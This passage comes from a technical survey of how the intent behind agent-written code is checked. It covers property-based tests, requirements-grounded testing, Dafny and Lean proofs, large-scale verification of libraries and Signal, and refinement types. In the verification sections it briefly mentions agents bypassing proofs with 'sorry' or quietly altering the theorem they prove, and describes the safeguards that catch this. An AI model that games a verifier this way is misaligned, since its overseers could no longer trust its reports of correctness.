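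The instructions also made a big difference. When asked only for a failing test, Opus 4.8 found 39.3% of the bugs, because it usually stopped after the first one. Telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation produced most of the improvement, and adding a list of useful kinds of property did almost nothing. The property-based prompt lowered the score of the weaker Grok 4.1 Fast by 8 points. So it seems worth telling a strong agent to test every documented rule, though the experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of using Hypothesis.

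### Bugs that agents have found in real software

Bugs planted by researchers may not resemble those in ordinary software. Maaz and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, ran the tests, and reconsidered each failure before reporting a bug. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of its 984 reports, drawn at random from the four-fifths that a model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be real bugs (95% confidence interval 42–70%) and 32% to be both real and worth reporting.

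Each report cost $5.56, which the researchers convert to $9.93 per real bug by assuming that 56% of all the reports are right. That share is probably optimistic, because their sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth. The top-scoring reports were more reliable, and 18 of the 21 with full marks described real bugs. The researchers sent five bugs to maintainers, who merged three patches. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, says the team reviewed bugs carefully before disclosing them, so as not to burden maintainers unnecessarily.

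A failed property does not show whether the program or the property is wrong. One agent expected a function called `easter()` to return a Sunday and found years when it did not. The maintainers replied that the behavior was intended, because the function can use the Julian calendar, but agreed it was confusing.

Naziri and colleagues tried the same kind of agent, now with Claude Opus 5, on harder targets. They chose two programs in each of five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and engines that serve language models. Many of these programs take input in their own language, such as database queries or C programs, so the generator has to write valid text in that language. The researchers covered 742 features and filed 180 bug reports.

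| Outcome of the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, new and fixed | 23 |
| Confirmed, new and awaiting a fix | 42 |
| Confirmed, but someone else had already reported it | 44 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| Awaiting a response | 68 |

Maintainers have confirmed 65 new bugs, at least one in each of the ten programs. They rejected very few reports, partly because a model had discarded false alarms and the researchers had read and reproduced every remaining bug before filing it. In a separate sample of 30 distinct test failures without this filtering, only nine were real bugs.

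Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The rest were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it includes some statement of what the right result would be. Property-based tests include such a statement, which is their main difference from fuzzers, tools that feed a program many generated inputs and mostly watch for crashes. In a 12-hour comparison on two compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut ran more of the compilers' code and found 23 crashes, while the agent's tests found four, all different from MetaMut's. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two, using a fuzzer to generate the inputs and a language model to write the properties.

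Some documented properties are still hard to test because the program does not show the relevant behaviour. The job scheduler cronie, for instance, does not report whether it has read a line as a setting or as a job. The agent tested this indirectly by writing 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, and then adding the line in question. An error meant cronie had counted the line as a setting.

### Where the property comes from

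In Naziri and colleagues' study, 78% of the tests checked a property stated in the documentation, and 14% checked one stated in the code. Taking properties from documentation works well for mature software, whose documentation records what people have long expected of it. If an agent has just written the program, it probably wrote the documentation too, so the documentation may not record what people expect.

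Suppose a user wanted [1,3,4] and the coding agent wrote the `dict.fromkeys` version of `remove_duplicates`. A second agent reads the code and proposes the property "the output contains each distinct number exactly once". The code satisfies this property for every list, so the tests pass even though the first agent misread the request. If anyone corrects the function later, the test will fail and the correction will look like a bug. Contracts copied from faulty code carry the same risk.

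One remedy is to base the tests on stated requirements. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measures how much this helps on eight small tasks, such as parsing Roman numerals. Two Claude models wrote 48 programs from short requests that left out some of the rules, and 30 of them had bugs. One of the models then wrote tests without seeing the code.

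| What the tester received | Buggy programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request only | 0 |
| The request, with an instruction to plan what to cover | 2 |
| The request, with an instruction to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 |
| The request and the full rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request, with an instruction to write property-based tests | 28 |
| The request and the full rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

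Property-based tests did nearly as well as the full list of rules, because random inputs include odd values that a tester might not choose by hand. But 2 of the 15 sets of property-based tests rejected a correct program. Both required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII", although the rules forbade only invalid characters. Haeri and Ghelichi treat this as an invented requirement, but some users would want that error, and a tester who has only the request cannot know whether a given user does.

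The comparison somewhat favors the testers who had the rules, because the coding model did not have them. A coding model given the same rules might have avoided many of the bugs. The tests were also only as complete as the rules. When the researchers deleted the rules about invalid inputs, the tester caught 6 of the 30 buggy programs.

Haeri and Ghelichi hid the code from every tester because, they write, a tester who sees buggy code tends to treat the bug as intended. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cite this claim as a finding in *Spec-Driven PBT* and add some evidence of their own. In spot checks, their agent wrote tests that closely followed the code even when it also had the requirements. They therefore made it write an initial set of properties from the requirements before it could open the code. It could then add properties and use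 the code to find inputs that might break them, but it was never to use the code to decide what was right.

They compared this agent with one based on Maaz and colleagues' design, which was given only the code. Both used Claude Opus 5 to test 25 applications that coding agents had built from detailed requirements documents. The agent with the requirements found 126 bugs using 566 tests, and the agent with only the code found 113 using 1,384. Only 70 of the 169 distinct bugs were found by both agents.

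The bugs that only one agent found also differed in kind. Of those found only by the agent that had the requirements, 61% concerned faulty logic or mishandled changes over time. In a photo-sharing application, for example, following a public account was supposed to take effect immediately, but it did not if the user had asked to follow the account while it was still private, because the old request stayed pending. Of those found only by the agent that had just the code, 49% concerned malformed or extreme inputs, which a requirements document is unlikely to list in full. One such input was an invalid quantity that crashed a shopping cart.

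One bug that both testing agents found shows the danger of relying on the code alone. The requirements for a chat application allowed members with the right permission to remove anyone who did not outrank them. The programmer agent implemented this rule twice, once for displaying the "kick" button and once for the removal itself. For two members of equal rank, the application hid the button but allowed the removal. The testing agent that saw only the code proposed forbidding the removal, which would have made its test pass but violated the requirement. The agent with the requirements correctly proposed showing the button instead.

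These counts do not isolate the effect of the requirements, because the two agents had different prompts and one had more information. A model also decided which failures were real bugs, although it did not know which agent had found them, and a human check of 25 supported its judgement each time. In a more closely matched comparison, properties from the requirements alone revealed fewer bugs than properties from the code alone. The case for starting from the requirements is therefore that they reveal different bugs, and it is probably best to use both sources. On PBT-Bench, where both agents had the documentation, the results were much closer, with the agents finding 88% and 85% of the planted bugs.

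Requirements cannot help where they are themselves ambiguous: a tester who has only the words "remove duplicates" must guess, as the coding agent did.

### Using properties to steer the code

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses properties during coding, whereas the studies so far used them to test finished programs. One agent writes a program, and another proposes five properties from the problem description and turns them into checks. The system drops any check that conflicts with the worked examples in the problem. For instance, an example showing that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,3,4] would rule out a check that expects one 2 to remain. The system then runs the program on 64 generated inputs. If the program breaks a property on any of them, the coding agent receives the shortest failing input, the program's output and the broken property, and tries again, up to five times.

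On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 63.1% of the problems without feedback and 75.5% with PGS. The best rival method reached 72.8%, so most of the gain came from having feedback at all. The form of the feedback also mattered. In a separate experiment on the hardest problems, the success rate was 28.1% before any correction. It rose to 32.0% when the model saw the expected and actual outputs for its failures, and to 36.2% when it was instead told which general rule the same failures had broken.

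In one analysis by He, Chen and colleagues, 25.3% of the initial results were wrong answers. The properties turned about half of these into explicit failures, but in the other half the wrong program satisfied every property.

Amazon's Kiro, a commercial programming environment built around a coding agent, offers property-based tests. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* describes how Kiro extracts properties from the user's requirements, which follow a fixed pattern, roughly "when this happens, the system shall do that". In a car sales application, one property might be that any car a user adds to their favourites then appears in their list. Each property stays linked to the requirement it came from. If a test fails, the user can decide with the agent whether to change the code, the test or the requirement. The tests are optional by default, and Kiro's documentation warns that a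 weak or mistaken property will pass while the software is still wrong.

The published evidence for Kiro consists of examples. Kiro's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* describes a chat application that stores users' access keys. The test checked a round-trip property, that a saved key comes back unchanged. It failed on the 75th generated input because the code mishandled prototypes, through which JavaScript objects inherit built-in features. If about one input in 75 triggers a bug like this, a run of 100 inputs would miss it about a quarter of the time.

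Before it writes any code or tests for a bug fix, Kiro shows the user the condition under which the bug occurs, what should happen instead, and its explanation of the cause. The user can then ask for changes, for example if the condition is too narrow. Next, Kiro runs tests for the fix on the unfixed code, where they should fail in the way the explanation predicts. If they pass, either the explanation is wrong or the tests do not capture the bug, and Kiro has to analyse the problem again before changing the program.

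## Stating intent as contracts that a verifier proves

A property-based test can pass only because none of its 100 random lists contained the same number three times. A verifier instead treats the input as an unknown list of any length and tries to prove from the program's text that the contract holds for every such list. Someone has to supply the proof, or enough hints for a tool to find it, and language models have recently become good at this.

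### How Dafny checks a function

Here is the running example in Dafny, for a user who wants [1,3,4]:

```dafny
method RemoveDuplicates(numbers: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in result <==> multiset(numbers)[x] == 1
{
  result := [];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |numbers|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |numbers|
    invariant forall x :: x in result <==>
      x in numbers[..i] && multiset(numbers)[x] == 1
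  {
    if multiset(numbers)[numbers[i]] == 1 {
      result := result + [numbers[i]];
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. A precondition would start with `requires`, but this function accepts any list, so it needs none. The loop visits each position in turn and keeps a number if it occurs exactly once in the whole list. The two `invariant` lines help Dafny with the proof and have no effect when the program runs.

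Dafny converts the contract and the code into a proof obligation, a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the code meets the contract. The conversion rests on Dijkstra's idea of a weakest precondition. For a piece of code S and a condition Q, wp(S, Q) is the least demanding condition that, if it holds before S runs, guarantees that S finishes with Q true. A function with precondition P, body S and postcondition Q meets its contract if

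P ⇒ wp(S, Q)

Everything the code needs to end correctly must follow from what the caller has promised. The verifier calculates what the code needs by working backwards from the last statement, using a rule for each kind of statement.

| Code | Weakest precondition for Q |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Q, with e in place of x |
| `S; T` | wp(S, wp(T, Q)) |
| `if b { S } else { T }` | b ⇒ wp(S, Q), and not b ⇒ wp(T, Q) |

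Suppose `i <= |numbers|` must hold after `i := i + 1`, where `|numbers|` is the length of the list. Replacing `i` with `i + 1` gives the condition that must hold before the assignment, `i + 1 <= |numbers|`. The loop body runs only while `i < |numbers|`, which means the same thing for whole numbers, so `i <= |numbers|` holds after the assignment.

These rules cannot handle a loop by themselves because the number of passes depends on the input, so the program needs an invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and after every pass. The longer invariant above requires `result` to contain exactly the numbers from the first `i` positions that occur once in the whole list. For [1,2,3,2,4], `i` is 3 after three passes and `result` is [1,3].

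The invariant replaces one question about an unknown number of passes with three simpler ones:

- Does it hold at the start? Yes, because `result` is empty and so are the first zero positions.
- Does a single pass preserve it? If the next number occurs once, the code appends it, as the invariant requires for `i + 1`. If it occurs more often, the code leaves `result` alone, which is also right.
- Does it imply the postcondition at the end? The loop stops when `i` equals the length of the list. The first `i` positions are then the whole list, and the invariant turns into the `ensures` line.

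This is a proof by induction, so it covers lists of every length. Dafny also automatically checks that the loop eventually stops and that `numbers[i]` never reads past the end of the list.

If the programmer deletes the longer invariant, Dafny rejects the program even though the code is still correct. Dafny does not infer what a loop does from its body, so without that invariant it could not prove anything about `result` after the loop ends. Finding a suitable invariant is often the hardest part of a proof in Dafny. The invariant must be strong enough to imply the postcondition, and each pass through the loop must preserve it.

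Dafny sends the obligations to the SMT solver Z3, which searches for values that would make them false. If Z3 shows that there are none, the function is correct with respect to its contract. Otherwise Z3 may return a possible counterexample or run out of time, and neither outcome proves that the code is wrong. No procedure can settle every formula with a `forall` over all integers, so Z3 uses rules of thumb to choose which cases to consider. A programmer can help by adding `assert` statements for intermediate facts, which Z3 proves and then uses in the rest of the proof.

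Such proofs can be fragile. Z3 had helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but when people tried to verify whole programs with it, small edits to the code broke the proofs (Lean, 2026). This was the background when Z3's creator, Leonardo de Moura, started the Lean project in 2013.

Verus applies the same method to Rust, with the same `requires` and `ensures` keywords. In both languages the verifier checks one function at a time. When it checks a function that calls `RemoveDuplicates`, it must prove that the precondition of `RemoveDuplicates` holds, and can then assume only the postcondition. This keeps each proof manageable in a large program, but an incomplete contract can block a proof elsewhere. For example, the contract above doesn't state that the result preserves the original order, so the verifier could not assume this when checking a caller.

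### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the proof is a text of its own, separate from the function. Here is the same example:

```lean
def removeDuplicates (numbers : List Int) : List Int :=
  numbers.filter (fun x => numbers.count x == 1)

theorem mem_removeDuplicates (numbers : List Int) (x : Int) :
    x ∈ removeDuplicates numbers ↔ numbers.count x = 1 := by
  simp only [removeDuplicates, List.mem_filter, beq_iff_eq]
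  constructor
  · intro h
    exact h.2
  · intro h
    exact ⟨List.count_pos_iff.mp (by omega), h⟩
```

The function keeps the numbers whose count is 1. The theorem serves as the postcondition, and everything after `by` is the proof. The `simp` line replaces `removeDuplicates` with its definition. The proof must then show that "x is in the list and occurs once" means the same as "x occurs once". One direction is immediate, and the other needs the fact that a number with a positive count must be in the list. The proof cites this fact by name from Lean's library, whereas in Dafny the solver has to find that step automatically. This function has no explicit loop, so the proof has no invariant, but proofs about recursive functions usually need induction in some form.

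Commands such as `simp` and `omega` are small programs, called tactics, that generate detailed proofs. Lean's kernel then checks each step against a short list of logical rules. If a faulty tactic or a language model produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it. Rocq, an older system formerly known as Coq, works the same way.

The kernel itself could have a bug. One safeguard is to check the same proof with several independently written kernels. According to Lean, disagreement between them can expose bugs that none would catch alone.

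### What has to be trusted

Every proof is relative to its contract. What else must be right depends on the method.

| Method | What must be right, besides the contract |
|---|---|
| Dafny or Verus | The translation into logical formulas, the solver and the compiler |
| Lean, for a program written in Lean | The kernel, the axioms and the compiler |
| A kernel-checked proof about the compiled program | The kernel, the axioms and the formal model of the processor and operating system |

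An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, so one bad axiom can make a false theorem provable. When Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, it confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool compared the statement the agents had proved with the one in Lean's mathematics library. The comparison mattered because the kernel checks only that a proof fits its theorem, so it would still accept a valid proof of a theorem that an agent had quietly altered.

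Software needs the same two checks, but the second is harder because "remove duplicates" can reasonably be stated in two ways, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem has an agreed statement.

### How agents write verified code

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple form of the loop that agents use. "Vericoding" is the paper's word for generating code and proof from a formal specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language. The model receives a file with the contract filled in and gaps where the code and proof belong. After the model fills the gaps, a filter looks for known ways of bypassing the proof, such as Lean's `sorry`, which marks a step as unproved. The verifier then checks the whole file. If either check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, with up to five attempts for most tasks.

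In the running example, an agent might first write the Dafny loop with only the invariant about `i`. Dafny would report that it could not prove the postcondition. The agent has to work out why, since the message would be much the same if the code were wrong. Here it should add the missing invariant. If it had instead written the program from the previous section that adds a number, removes it and adds it again, it would have to change the code, because the postcondition is false for [0,0,0] and no invariant could make the proof succeed.

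Bursuc and colleagues let the model rewrite the code as well as the proof between attempts, so it can choose an algorithm that is easier to verify. The slow `multiset` version above is easy to prove, while a single-pass version that keeps a table of counts would need further invariants about the table. A contract for correct results does not constrain speed, so an agent that only has to satisfy the verifier may well choose the slow version.

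### Progress on small programs

The vericoding benchmark appeared in September 2025 and was then the largest of its kind, with 12,504 formal specifications. Bursuc and colleagues used the 10,868 that passed quality checks. Language models without special training succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny code, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

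The three headline figures are not a fair comparison of the languages, because 4,006 of the 6,368 Lean tasks came from a collection that had no Dafny or Verus version. AlgoVeri, a 2026 benchmark, avoids this problem by using the same 77 classical algorithms with identical contracts in all three languages. Dafny was still the easiest for models and Lean the hardest. That fits how the tools work, because Dafny's solver fills in many steps that have to be written out in a Lean proof.

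Bursuc and colleagues also tried adding a plain-language description of each task to its formal specification, but this did not significantly improve the success rate. That is not very surprising, because success meant that the verifier accepted the code, and the contract already contained everything the verifier would check. The description could have led a model to write code closer to what people wanted, for instance by producing output in an order they preferred, without changing the score. The result is evidence that models can work from a contract alone, but it doesn't show whether the contract captured what the user wanted. In a random sample of translated specifications, the researchers found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy.

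CLEVER and VERINA, two smaller benchmarks in Lean, require the model to write the specification too. CLEVER has 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. The model reads an English description, writes a formal specification, and proves that it is equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. The model must also write the function and prove that the function satisfies the reference specification. When CLEVER came out in 2025, the best systems completed both halves for just one problem, with a ten-minute limit. VERINA, which has 189 problems, compares the model's specification with the reference mainly through tests, because the automated prover it tries first rarely gives a conclusive result.

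In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used CLEVER to test Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Claude Code did best under the benchmark's own rules, scoring 59 of 161. But the agents often failed because the reference specification was wrong. The paper's audit found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

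Many of the faults were slips in writing Lean. In 15 problems, the reference used "and" where it needed "if … then". Someone who means "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number" might write "the list is not empty and the result is its largest number". No function can satisfy that, because no function can stop its caller from passing an empty list. Another 21 references were based on a misreading of the English description. Two problems were infeasible because a proof would have had to settle an open conjecture in mathematics.

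Sosso and colleagues therefore also counted how often an agent wrote its own reasonable specification, wrote a function, and proved that the function satisfied the specification. Claude did this for 96.2% of the problems whose supplied parts had no defects (151 of 157), GPT-5.4 for 90.4%, and Kimi for 75.2%. The agents themselves judged whether a specification was reasonable, although the researchers inspected Claude's work and found it reliable. Better models account for only part of the rise from one problem, because these agents also had long running times and tools for searching Lean's library, which the earlier systems lacked.

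For small functions, then, writing the proof is no longer the main obstacle. The gap between 151 and 59 comes mostly from what the agents proved. In 13 problems, the reference and the agents' specifications were both defensible but interpreted the description differently. Many of the differences concerned inputs at the edge of what the function should accept. In such cases, the user would receive a function with a valid proof for an interpretation they may not have intended.

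Claude did a little better when it could offer several readings. The researchers went back to 24 problems that had a sound reference, which Claude's specification had failed to match even with extra guidance. They asked for all the admissible readings, up to four per problem, and in nine cases one of them matched the reference. Someone would still have to pick the right one from the list.

A finished proof also does not show that the specification was sound. For 34 of the problems with a faulty reference, Claude wrote a function and proved that the function met the reference. Attempts at a proof exposed only about half of the faulty references. The others were found when Claude compared the reference with a specification of its own.

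### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

HumanEval exercises take a few lines of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported proofs about real libraries, done with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

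The researchers took the properties from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source projects, so they did not have to decide for themselves what each library should do. Each project supplies small test programs that pass the fuzzer's inputs to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 of these programs exit normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory the program should be using, which attackers can often exploit.

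The fuzz test and the proof both check for the same failures, but the proof covers every input within the limit. A fuzzer, like a property-based test, can miss a bug for years if very few inputs trigger it.

Rocq's kernel checked about 180 million lines of proofs, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), so nobody has to read them. OpenNET also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The work took a few weeks, whereas Anthropic notes that formal verification used to need years of expert effort.

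The guarantee covers only the parts of the 123 libraries that the test programs reach. It also assumes a simplified computer with one thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a RISC-V processor, which is far less common in everyday computers than Intel's x86 or ARM. Where Claude had to fix a bug to complete a proof, the proof applies to the repaired code, and anyone running the old version still has the bug. Claude found no proof for some test programs. Anthropic is publishing their specifications, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to verify the work.

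The choice of processor matters because these proofs are about compiled code. They don't rely on trusting the compiler, but the same library compiled for a different processor is a different program and needs its own proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM, with a different standard C library. The proofs are still some evidence about those versions, since many memory errors come from the source code they all share.

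Leip's team, from the security firm Zellic and its partner V12, has begun to extend the method to x86, which is much harder to model. The C library's routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version that the team had to verify. The team has proved a security property for complete runs of an x86 program under Linux, from launch to exit. The theorem assumes one specific processor, and it holds even if the program crashes during startup, before reaching its own code. The team states both conditions, but a reader who knew only that the program was "formally verified" would probably not guess them.

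Leip argues that people need to examine only the checker, the model of the processor and the statements proved. The checker and the model can be examined once and then used for many proofs, and the statements are far shorter than the proofs.

### Safety properties and contracts for a particular function

The researchers could cover 123 libraries in a few weeks partly because almost every user of every library wants it not to crash or corrupt memory. A tool can generate such a requirement without knowing what the program is for. Dafny does this on a small scale when it checks that the index in `numbers[i]` is within the list's bounds. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a similar effort for the standard library, which nearly all Rust programs depend on. Progress levelled off while people wrote the safety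 contracts by hand, then went much further with automatically generated checks.

But a safety proof would not determine what "remove duplicates" means. A function that keeps one copy of each number would pass the kind of check that Claude's proofs provide, and so would one that always returns an empty list, because neither crashes. If a fuzz test contains assertions about the library's results, however, the proof covers those assertions too.

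Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls it a "logic bug" when software breaks the implicit rules for its behavior. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. When a coding agent silently misreads a request, the error is even harder to detect, because the code may follow a consistent set of rules that the user never wanted.

A contract can rule out errors like these only if it describes what the particular program should do. In the same project, OpenNET reports, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard, RFC 1950. This establishes much more than safety, because code that never crashed but garbled every file would not meet the standard. However, the intent was already written down in the standard, as it was in the internet standards that 3DGen turned into parsers.

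Google DeepMind's work on the Signal messaging protocol is a more demanding case. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved several of the protocol's security guarantees for the compiled code of Signal's own library. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. No tool could derive that goal from the code. An agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. Lean's kernel accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification.

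The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. With roughly 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, reviewers have far less to check, but 26,000 lines is still a lot, and an error in them could undermine the result without causing any proof to fail. The proofs also leave out much of the library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that they cover a small program built around the library for one-to-one messaging.

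*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the researchers applied their system to old versions of Signal with known flaws. The system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This was a good test of the specifications, because a specification too weak to exclude the flaws would have let them through. The project took four weeks, and the system found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the current version it examined.

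Signal's designers had spent years stating what the protocol should guarantee, but someone who types "remove duplicates" has not spelled out what they want. The two readings of that request lead to almost identical contracts. The Dafny postcondition for [1,3,4] ends in `== 1`. Changing this to `>= 1` requires the result to contain every number that appears in the list, which suits a user who wants [1,2,3,4]. An agent could write a program for either contract and prove it correct in Dafny.

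## Stating intent as refinement types

In Dafny, the type of `RemoveDuplicates` records only that it turns one list of integers into another, and the contract follows on separate lines. A refinement type puts the condition inside the type. For example,

{v : Int | v > 0}

is the type of every integer v that is greater than zero. A function whose argument has this type has a precondition, and a function whose result has this type has a postcondition.

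### From types to implications

An ordinary type checker accepts an `Int` wherever the program needs an `Int`. With refinement types, the checker must also determine whether one condition implies another. Rothgang, Peyrot and colleagues (2026), in *Lava*, illustrate this with a program that divides 42 by x, where x has the type {x : Int | 5 < x} and the division accepts only divisors greater than zero. The program is safe if the type of x is a subtype of the type that the division expects, meaning that every value of the former also belongs to the latter. The rule is

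{x : B | p} is a subtype of {x : B | q} if K and p ⇒ q

where B is an ordinary type and K is everything the checker knows at that point in the program. Here the checker asks an SMT solver whether 5 < x ⇒ 0 < x, which is true for every integer.

K includes the conditions of any branches the program has taken. *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (Gamboa, Reese and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an absolute-value function that returns n if n > 0 and −n otherwise. To show that the result is never negative, the checker must prove one implication per branch. For the second branch, this is "not n > 0 ⇒ −n ≥ 0".

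Refinement types are especially useful for preventing a program from reading past the end of a list. This function in Liquid Haskell, an extension of the language Haskell, returns the number at position i, counting from 0:

```haskell
{-@ get :: xs:[Int] -> {i:Int | 0 <= i && i < len xs} -> Int @-}
get :: [Int] -> Int -> Int
get (x:xs) i = if i == 0 then x else get xs (i - 1)
```

The top line is the refinement type, and the type of `i` excludes every position outside the list. Suppose an agent fetches the last number with `get xs (length xs - 1)`. If n is the length of the list, the checker knows only that n ≥ 0, so it must prove

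n ≥ 0 ⇒ 0 ≤ n − 1 and n − 1 < n

This implication is false when n is 0, so Liquid Haskell rejects the call, and the agent has to decide what should happen with an empty list. If the agent puts the call in a branch that runs only when the list is non-empty, the left-hand side becomes n > 0 and the implication holds.

### What fits in a type for "remove duplicates"

Whichever reading the user has in mind, the result should be no longer than the input. That is easy to state as a type:

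```haskell
{-@ removeDuplicates :: numbers:[Int] -> {v:[Int] | len v <= len numbers} @-}
removeDuplicates :: [Int] -> [Int]
removeDuplicates numbers = singles numbers numbers

{-@ singles :: xs:[Int] -> [Int] -> {v:[Int] | len v <= len xs} @-}
singles :: [Int] -> [Int] -> [Int]
singles [] whole = []
singles (x:xs) whole
  | count x whole == 1 = x : singles xs whole
  | otherwise          = singles xs whole
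```

The helper `singles` goes through the list and keeps each number that occurs once in the whole input. (`count`, defined elsewhere, returns how often a number occurs.) Let r be the result for the rest of the list, after x. From the helper's own type, the checker may assume that len r ≤ len xs. It then has two implications to prove:

- If the function keeps x: len r ≤ len xs ⇒ 1 + len r ≤ 1 + len xs
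- If it drops x: len r ≤ len xs ⇒ len r ≤ 1 + len xs

A solver can prove both without any hints, but the type rules out very little. For [1,2,3,2,4], it accepts [1,3,4], [1,2,3,4], the unchanged input and the empty list. The solver can also reason about sets, so the programmer could require every number in the result to come from the input, but all four outputs would still pass.

Requiring exactly the numbers that occur once is harder, because the condition involves `count`, which is recursive, and must hold for every integer x. Liquid Haskell uses liquid types, which restrict conditions to logics that a solver can always decide. For other conditions, the programmer usually has to write part of the proof as a lemma. Domínguez and Spiwack (2025) explain in *Refinement-Types Driven Development* that a lemma in Liquid Haskell is an ordinary function whose result type states the fact and whose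 body is the proof. Here the lemma would take any x and any list, and its result type would state that x is in the output exactly when it occurs once in the input. The proof also needs a more general fact about `singles`, which is essentially the loop invariant from the Dafny version.

F*, a language designed for writing programs together with their proofs, allows the whole condition in the type:

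```fstar
val remove_duplicates (numbers: list int)
  : Tot (result: list int
      {forall (x: int). mem x result <==> count x numbers = 1})
```

This means the same as the Dafny postcondition, so it still allows repeated numbers and any order.

### Liquid Haskell, Flux and F*

*Flux* (Lehmann, Geller and colleagues, 2022) adds liquid types to Rust. Its vector type (a vector is a list that can grow) includes the vector's length n, and the function that reads an element takes an index of type `usize{v : v < n}`. A `usize` is never negative, so the type needs no lower bound.

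Flux can infer many loop invariants. One of the paper's examples starts with an empty vector and appends a zero while i < n, adding 1 to i each time. The type specifies a vector of length n. Flux treats the conditions on the loop's variables as unknowns, collects the implications they must satisfy, and searches a small set of simple formulas for a solution. It can find that the vector's length always equals i and that i never exceeds n. When the loop stops, i equals n, so the vector has the required length. In the Dafny version of `RemoveDuplicates`, the programmer had to write the invariant `0 <= i <= |numbers|` by hand.

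Lehmann and colleagues compared Flux with Prusti, a contract-based verifier for Rust, on programs that manipulate vectors and on parts of a security library. Flux needed about half as many lines of specification and ran about ten times as fast. Prusti also needed loop invariants, which added an average of 9% to the code, while Flux needed none. However, the comparison tested the kinds of properties Flux was built for, and the researchers acknowledge that Prusti can prove detailed functional correctness that Flux cannot.

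| | What a type can express | What the tool works out |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid Haskell | Arithmetic, lengths and sets, with lemmas for harder facts | Most types inside a function, if the programmer supplies the function's own type |
| Flux | Arithmetic, sizes and simple facts about the elements of a collection | Types inside a function, including many loop invariants |
| F* | Almost any logical statement | Many of the proofs, using the solver Z3, but the programmer states the conditions and adds lemmas when Z3 fails |

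*Gradual Liquid Type Inference* (2018) describes Liquid Haskell's error messages as obscure when automatic inference fails. The user also has to trust a lot of software, including the Haskell compiler, the type checker and the solver. Lava, the tool by Rothgang and colleagues, reduces that reliance by translating Liquid Haskell programs into Rocq, which checks the proofs again, but Lava supports only part of the language.

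### Types as a lasting record of intent

Using a refinement type to state what a program should do predates coding agents. *Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types* (2015) presents Synquid, a system in which the user supplies a refinement type as the goal and a search algorithm looks for a program that fits it.

With an agent, much of the benefit comes after the original task is done. A refinement type is part of the function's signature, so the checker applies it to every caller, including code that another agent writes a year later without seeing the original request. If that agent calls `get xs (length xs)`, the check fails. If somebody tightens the type of `get`, the checker finds the existing calls that no longer satisfy it.

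Dafny and Verus contracts do this too. Types have the further advantage of attaching conditions to the data itself. In Lava's main example, a list type requires every element to be greater than 5, so any function that takes a number out of the list can rely on this without a contract of its own. In Flux, if two variables have the type "non-negative integer", swapping them with Rust's standard `swap` function preserves that guarantee without anyone writing a specification for `swap`. Domínguez and Spiwack add that functions with and without refinement types work together, so a team can start with the few functions where a guarantee is most valuable.

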